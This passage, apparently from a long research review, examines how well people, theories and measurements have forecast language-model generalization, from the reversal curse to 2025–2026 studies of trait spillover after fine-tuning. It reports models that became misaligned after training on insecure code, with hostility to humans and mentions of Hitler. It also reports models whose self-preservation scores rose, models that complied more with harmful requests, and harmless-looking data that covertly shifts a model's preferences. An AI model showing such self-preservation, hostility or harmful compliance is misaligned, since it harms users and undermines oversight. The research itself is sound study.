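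Michaël, the interviewer, asked Evans about Byrnes's argument that fine-tuning only links a new name to a concept the model already has. Evans thought this could be part of the explanation. But he said that even if there is a possible way for models to reach a result, it can still be surprising that they do.

### Claims made once the results were out

Nanda called the reversal failure unsurprising because of his look-up argument. James Betker, an AI researcher, wrote in *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (October 2023) that he hadn't been very surprised either when he first heard about it, but his reasoning was closer to Branwen's. He compared a model's activations to a processor's registers, a small set of slots for the data it is currently using. Because space is limited, he argued, training teaches the model to load only the facts that help it predict the next word. Facts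 about Tom Cruise often help, but Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name is so rare that learning what goes with it would waste capacity, at least below a certain scale.

Betker may well have been unsurprised, and the reason he gave may partly explain the failure on celebrities' parents, but it doesn't explain the failure on invented people. Daphne Barrington's name and description appeared equally often in training. The failure also didn't shrink as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

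Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, makes the stronger claim that his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* gave principled reasons to expect such failures. In his view, a network can't reliably extend a general rule beyond its training examples unless it has explicit variables and operations that work on them. He traces the point to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that anyone who can understand *a* in relation to *b* should also be able to understand *b* in relation to *a*.

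If Marcus is right, this older theory implied the result before anyone tested it. The theory suggests that reversal will be difficult, but it doesn't easily explain why the same models can reverse invented facts in the prompt, with names they have never seen. Marcus calls that template matching, but a model whose template works for any name already has something close to a variable. The theory also gives no reason to expect that a model trained on scattered examples of a function could define it.

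Another difference is that the 1988 argument, as Marcus presents it, is about being able to understand two relations, whereas Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could recall one fact when prompted with either half of it. Marcus says he wishes he had thought to write their paper, so he had evidently not drawn their conclusion from his own theory.

People who admit to surprise deserve slightly more trust, because admitting it doesn't help their reputation. The commenter who would have confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models had thought that training compresses text into abstractions, so that a model could express the connection between Tom Cruise and his mother in many different ways. Another commenter pointed out that the result also counts against the idea that language models simply simulate people, because a simulated person who knew who Tom Cruise's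 mother was could easily answer the reverse question.

Evans told Marcus that some people were very surprised by the reversal curse because they had thought models couldn't have such a basic limitation. The person who later reviewed the *Connecting the Dots* post also admitted that they hadn't predicted its results.

The table sorts the main statements by the four kinds.

| Kind | Who | When | What they expected or claimed | What happened |
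|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Leo Gao | January 2023 | Models will keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning | Wrong on both test questions |
| Forecast | Several commenters and an author of the reversal paper | September 2023 | Training on reversed text removes the failure | Right if names stay intact |
| Forecast | An author of the reversal paper | September 2023 | Models like BERT probably escape the failure | Mostly right |
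| Forecast | A commenter | September 2023 | Order matters less, or not at all, for facts that strong models learn in pretraining | Evidence against, but no exact test |
| Forecast | Branwen | September 2023 | No fix for reversal brings large gains on ordinary benchmarks | Some gains, but he set no threshold |
| Forecast | An audience member and Evans | December 2023 | Models retrieve facts too late to combine them | Partly right |
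| Forecast | Treutlein | 2024 | Models that predict a function better also define it better | Barely supported (correlation 0.16) |
| Forecast | Terry | Before his 2026 paper | Coastal model becomes more liberal, Southern model more conservative | Neither happened |
| Implied by a theory or measurement | Fodor and Pylyshyn, Marcus | 1988, 2001 | Neural networks fail to generalize relations | Fits reversal failure, but not the hidden facts |
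| Implied by a theory or measurement | Grosse's group | August 2023 | Sentences in the opposite order have little influence | Fits reversal failure |
| Implied by a theory or measurement | Byrnes | 2024 | Fine-tuning activates concepts the model already has | Fits self-description in 2025 |
| Explanation after the fact | Nanda | September 2023 | The reverse fact needs a separate entry | Later results mostly fit |
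| Explanation after the fact | Betker | October 2023 | Rare names aren't worth the capacity | Doesn't cover invented people |
| Later claim about surprise | Nanda, Betker | September and October 2023 | Reversal failure was unsurprising | No earlier forecast found |

A later claim to have been surprised doesn't fit any of the four kinds, so the table leaves it out.

### Expectations that nobody recorded

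No known forecast of the reversal failure from before September 2023 specifies both a test and a result. Thibodeau's 2022 remarks come closest. For the hidden facts, the best evidence of what people expected is Evans's informal poll, but he gave no numbers.

Despite these gaps, some people may have expected the results. One commenter claimed to have noticed the reversal failure earlier. This person said they would once have explained the weakness so that others could fix it, but were now glad that developers didn't know about it, because the developers' work might endanger humanity. Nobody can verify the claim, but it shows that people sometimes have reasons not to publish what they expect. Another commenter asked the researchers why they had published a finding that might help companies build more capable models.

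Other people saw the effect without recognizing it. One user asked ChatGPT what work had won Ed Witten his Fields Medal, the mathematics prize, in 1990. ChatGPT replied that Witten had never won one, but when asked who won the medal in 1990, it listed him among the winners. The user was confused and only connected this with a general pattern after reading about the reversal curse. Researchers may also have had clear expectations that they thought too obvious to write down or shared only with colleagues.

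Betley, Evans and colleagues used a better method for their insecure-code experiments, published in February 2025, which revealed emergent misalignment. Before releasing the results, they gave AI safety researchers a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible outcomes, and asked how surprising each one would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising overall, especially the models' mentions of Hitler and their hostility to humans. Mixing the outcomes helped hide which ones were real. This matters because people find a result easier to explain once they know it happened. But the researchers only had to rate results on a list, which is easier than predicting them unprompted.

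## 2025 and 2026: systematic attempts to forecast generalization

Asking people to rate a list of results is a quick way to learn what they expect, but it covers only a few experiments. In October 2026 Hunter and colleagues published a much larger test. They fine-tuned models to show one trait at a time and measured how the other traits changed, which gave them well over a thousand outcomes to forecast. They scored forecasts from theories, cheaper experiments and language models on the same scale.

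### Training for one trait and measuring the others

The 24 traits include narcissism, sycophancy, power-seeking, risk-seeking and willingness to help with harmful requests. For each trait, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 sample answers that showed it, then gave the model at least 100 new questions for each of the 24 traits. They did this with Qwen3.5-9B, the version of that model before assistant training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

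Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. The researchers converted each score *s* to

$$\ell(s)=\log\frac{s+0.5}{100.5-s}$$

This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90. Let $\bar\ell_B$ be the average of these values over the questions for trait B, and σ<sub>B</sub> their standard deviation. The effect on B of training for A is then

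$$S(A\to B)=\frac{\bar\ell_B(\text{after training for }A)-\bar\ell_B(\text{before})}{\sigma_B}$$

The researchers call this effect spillover. It was typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the trained trait, but much larger for some pairs of traits. Training models to claim that they are sentient raised their self-preservation score by 1.10 on average.

The researchers scored forecasts by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the spillover effects. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0. Because only the order counts, a forecaster who overestimates every effect threefold can still score 1, which makes this an easier test than predicting the size of a result.

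The forecasts also only needed to cover training that had worked. The researchers excluded 24 of 240 runs, across all their methods of bringing out a trait, because the intended trait had barely changed.

### What predicted the side effects of fine-tuning

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | What the forecaster needs first |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | Finished training runs on other models |
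| A prompt telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 | Tests of the prompted model |
| Average effect of training the same model for other traits | 0.58 | Many finished training runs |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no trait in particular | 0.34 | A few neutral training runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 to 0.35 | Definitions of the tests |
| The model's prediction about itself | About 0.24 | Definitions or sample answers |
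| The effect on A of training for B | 0.18 | The opposite training run |

The best predictor was the result of the same experiment on a different model. All three models trained on the same sample answers, so they may have picked up the same incidental features of the text. Hunter and colleagues point out that a natural answer always hints at more than one trait. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on ordinary answers written by three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with correlations of 0.90, 0.71 and 0.38, though the last was no better than chance.

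The forecast in the third row ignores which trait the training was for and assumes that the model will change as it usually does, yet it did as well as prompting the model to show the trait. Qwen3.5-9B consistently tended to drift back towards its earlier version, becoming less caring towards users and more willing to help with harmful requests. Much of the skill in forecasting these results therefore comes from knowing which traits change easily in a given model.

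Claude couldn't use that knowledge, because it had no results and gave one forecast for all three models. In eight versions of the task, the researchers told it which theory to assume, and in two they left the method open. In one theory, which came from research on hidden facts, fine-tuning makes a model infer a persona or value from the examples and apply it everywhere. In another, the model learns the simplest feature that fits the training data.

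None of the theories clearly beat open-ended judgment. The best-scoring theory attributes the transfer of traits to how close the weights of the model being trained are to those of the model that wrote the data. It scored about the same as Claude did with no theory. When the researchers repeated one of the open-ended versions with an identical prompt, its score varied between 0.29 and 0.35, so small differences in score between theories mean little.

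The theory that models resemble people scored 0.32. Claude predicted that two traits would move together if they go together in human personalities. These predictions were badly wrong for cooperation. Training models to cooperate made them less agreeable and raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and both effects are the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology.

The models predicted the direction of their own changes correctly 60% of the time, slightly less often than Claude, which reached 64% using its best theory. If models had useful private knowledge of how training would change them, they should have beaten an outsider that had never seen their results.

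### What it means that measurement won

Repeating an experiment on another model is useful because developers can try a dataset on a small model before using it on an expensive one. But it doesn't explain the result, and it can't help forecast the first experiment of its kind. In 2022, for example, no one could have forecast the reversal failure by looking up how an earlier model had done on the same test.

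The low scores don't refute the theories. Claude had to turn a short written summary of each theory into hundreds of numbers, and the theory's author might have done this better. But if any theory had determined most of the outcomes, telling Claude to follow it should have helped noticeably. A fairer test would supply the measured drift with every theory, then use the theory to predict what remains. That would show whether the theory can predict anything about the relation between two particular traits.

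The training method also matters. When Hunter and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring out the same traits, the spillover had a correlation of only 0.42 with the spillover from fine-tuning. The opposite training run predicted the effects of reinforcement learning fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, though it was nearly useless for predicting those of fine-tuning. A theory that considers only the trait cannot explain this difference.

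Measurement can do better still on a narrower question. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compares how often a model shows a trait in the subject it trained on with how often it shows it elsewhere. Let *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> be these two rates, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> the function that turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then, approximately,

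$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{in}})$$

The constants α and β depend much more on the two subjects than on the model. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.8 for β, a model that gives unsafe advice in half its medical answers would do so in about 16% of its answers on home repairs. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 42%.

This line fitted well for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, across five models with up to 14 billion weights. When the line was fitted without one model and then applied to that model, it typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. There were exceptions, such as one model with a slope of 0.16 when the others had slopes of at least 0.39.

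The formula makes one test unnecessary, but the forecaster still has to train the new model, measure *p*<sub>in</sub>, and have earlier results for the same two subjects. β can also change if training adjusts only part of the network. Limiting the changes to the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but had no such effect on sycophancy.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to do without the training run. They used text that looks harmless but shifts a model's preferences, for instance towards pandas. They ran the untrained model on the examples, averaged its internal activity at the last token, and added a multiple of that average to its activations while asking about its favourite animal. This resembles the single added vector that can make a model treat a codename as Tokyo, except that no training produces the vector. The results for Qwen3-14B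 were mixed:

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts are close, one has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and one is wrong altogether. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a forecaster couldn't have known beforehand which multiple would work best. Still, the method found risk in these datasets, where a keyword search and GPT-4o detected none.

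### Training a model to forecast its own training

The models that predicted their own spillover had no practice at it. A group of researchers described on the forum LessWrong how they had given a model that practice. They started from the fact that examples in a prompt are a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning on the same examples. Insecure code, for instance, causes emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on it, but not in one that merely reads it in the prompt. So they trained a model to close the gap:

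1. They chose two subjects, such as careers and personal finance.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad career advice, then asked it about money. It might recommend putting everything into shares.
3. They gave the original model some of the career examples in its prompt and asked it the same question. Without further training, it might simply refuse to give bad advice.
4. They trained the original model to give the fine-tuned copy's answer instead.
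5. They repeated this for many pairs of subjects and tested the result on pairs it hadn't practised.

Half of the 100 subjects supplied 2,500 pairs for practice, and every test pair included at least one new subject. A language model rated how evil each answer was, from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of the predicted answers with those of the fine-tuned copies' answers.

For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the trained forecaster beat every baseline, including the original model with the examples in its prompt and real answers from copies fine-tuned on the wrong subject. For a model with half a billion weights, the forecaster did worse than the wrong-subject answers. The smaller model's ratings varied almost entirely with the test question, so training had little effect for the forecaster to predict.

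Bad advice is a fairly easy case, as the researchers acknowledge, because anyone who has seen it spread between a few subjects can guess that it will spread to others. So they built a second collection from trivial preferences, such as how to apologize or how many books to read in a year. The method also did well on this collection, with a model of 14 billion weights, but some of the effects were still easy to guess. For example, a model trained to say it wanted to be an artist was more likely to say that it handled stress through creative activities.

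In one case where the method failed, a model fine-tuned on answers that used old German names for Polish cities, such as Danzig, named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and gave "German" as the aggressor. The forecaster, which had practised on a very different kind of data, answered Belgium and Montenegro.

Practice can also raise a model's score just by making its behaviour easier to predict. In one test by Blandfort and Pawar, fine-tuning improved models' predictions of their own bias, but it also made the models more typical, so predictions based on the average behaviour of other models improved too. The study of bad advice avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts with the behaviour of copies fine-tuned from the original model.

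The researchers then looked for results that a person couldn't have guessed. They assembled 50 pairs of reversal tasks, in which one dataset gave a relation, such as cause to effect, and the other gave its inverse. They also tried nine cases from the work on old bird names and similar data, 50 historical figures, and various personas and traits. None of these produced surprising generalization in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the researchers had nothing to test the forecaster on.

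They suspect that the models were too small, since the earlier experiments had used much larger ones. That is plausible for the bird names but less convincing for reversal, because the failure had already appeared in a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights. A more likely problem is that training in one direction barely changes the answers in the other, so a forecaster has almost nothing to learn from. Whatever the reason, the method remains untested on reversal, the case that started the debate.

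### The same model on a different day

All these forecasts treat a model's tendencies as fixed. In September 2026, Wen, Wu and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They studied Olmo 3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers have published their training data and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during pretraining).

One of their tests gives a model some sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next sum breaks the pattern, so a model that continues the sequence gets it wrong. The version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary test sets were stable throughout.

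Success at out-of-context inference also rose and fell repeatedly over pretraining. Wen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning different checkpoints on versions of the Locations and Functions tasks. Fine-tuning on insecure code had similarly uneven effects, making some checkpoints more harmful and others slightly safer.

The researchers tested several mundane explanations for the swings. The swings also appear in the probabilities of the answers, so they don't come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. A single further training step, even a large one, hardly changes the results. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings in the test with sums but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues think that general solutions compete with shallow ones for limited space in the network, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining may determine which wins. When they continued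 pretraining on text chosen to favour one kind of solution, the model used that kind more consistently on the sums.

This is hard to explain with the demand version of the usefulness account, because the checkpoints all trained on random samples of the same text, so the same inferences would have been useful at every stage. Byrnes's argument also needs to be extended, since a model that has seen two trillion tokens presumably has the concept of Beijing or Paris at every checkpoint. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the representations behind these inferences break and recover.

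Character traits appear to be more stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activations corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding these early directions to the finished model's activations still changes its behaviour. If the concepts behind hidden facts are equally durable, the instability may come from whether fine-tuning connects a new name to them. Nobody has yet tracked both the concepts and these connections in the same checkpoints.

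One popular idea is that simpler solutions generalize better, so Wen and colleagues tested whether the complexity of a model's activations and gradients could forecast its generalization. They tried several measures of complexity, picked the best layer for each, and compared the results with success on the tests that use examples in a prompt. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers reached 0.4 when the best layer was chosen the same way. The same measure could also correlate positively with success in one layer and negatively in another. It therefore seems unlikely that simplicity offers a shortcut to forecasting generalization, though these results don't refute the theory about small nuclear norms, which concerns a different quantity in a much simpler network.

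Direct tests worked better. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint that did well on their small tests and another that did badly, then trained both on mathematics. The first scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%.

### From one test set to another

A developer who can't test everything might hope that a model that generalizes well in one setting will also do so in others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this on a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models on one dataset and, at many points during training, tested them on seven others.

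A model that has learned the task better will usually score higher everywhere, which could make unrelated test sets look related. The researchers removed this effect. If *s*<sub>in</sub> is the score on the training dataset and *s*<sub>d</sub> the score on another test set *d*, they fitted a curve *f*<sub>d</sub> that predicts the second from the first and kept only the error:

$$e_d=s_d-f_d(s_{\mathrm{in}})$$

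They then calculated the correlation between the errors for two test sets. A positive value means that a model that does unexpectedly well on one tends to do unexpectedly well on the other.

The results followed no general pattern. Scores on the same two test sets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and larger models were no more consistent. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar test set and 49.7%, about chance, on another.

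This is compatible with the linear relationships for unsafe advice and sycophancy, which describe how the strength of what a model has learned can predict how far it spreads. Boglioni and colleagues removed that effect, and the differences that remained follow no simple rule. Their study covers only one task and two model families, so other tasks may be more regular.

### How much this says about facts

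Most of these forecasts concern traits that a model already has to some degree and that training strengthens or weakens. Reversing a fact instead requires the model to produce one particular name, and in the original experiments the probability of that name didn't change detectably.

The best predictor for traits would still have worked well for reversal once somebody had run the experiment, because GPT-3 models of every size failed the reversal test. It would have been less reliable for hidden facts, because GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones but GPT-3.5 could not.

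Prompting predicted the side effects of training for a trait fairly well, but it gave the wrong prediction for facts in both of the main experiments. Models could reverse the invented facts only when the facts were in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 could identify the hidden city only after training.

The weak result for opposite training runs, where training for trait A can raise trait B without training for B raising A, only superficially resembles the reversal curse. It compares two separate training runs, whereas the reversal curse is about two questions put to one trained model.

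In an earlier study, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) made predictions about facts themselves. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, the model also suggested vermilion as the colour of polluted water and human skin. The researchers measured this effect by calculating how many times more likely the keyword, in this case "vermilion", had become in other sentences on the same theme.

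The size of the effect was predictable before training. The lower the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text, the more the word later turned up where it didn't belong. Above a probability of about one in a thousand, there was little effect. The same relation held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. A possible reason, based on the gradient version of the usefulness account, is that training has to change the weights more to make an unlikely word likely, and some of that change affects other sentences.

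This is close to the kind of forecast that the reversal debate lacked, because it uses a measurement made in advance to predict the size of an effect. But it only covers the model writing "vermilion" in new contexts, and "vermilion" is the word it was trained to write. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the model could produce "joy" when given "vermilion".
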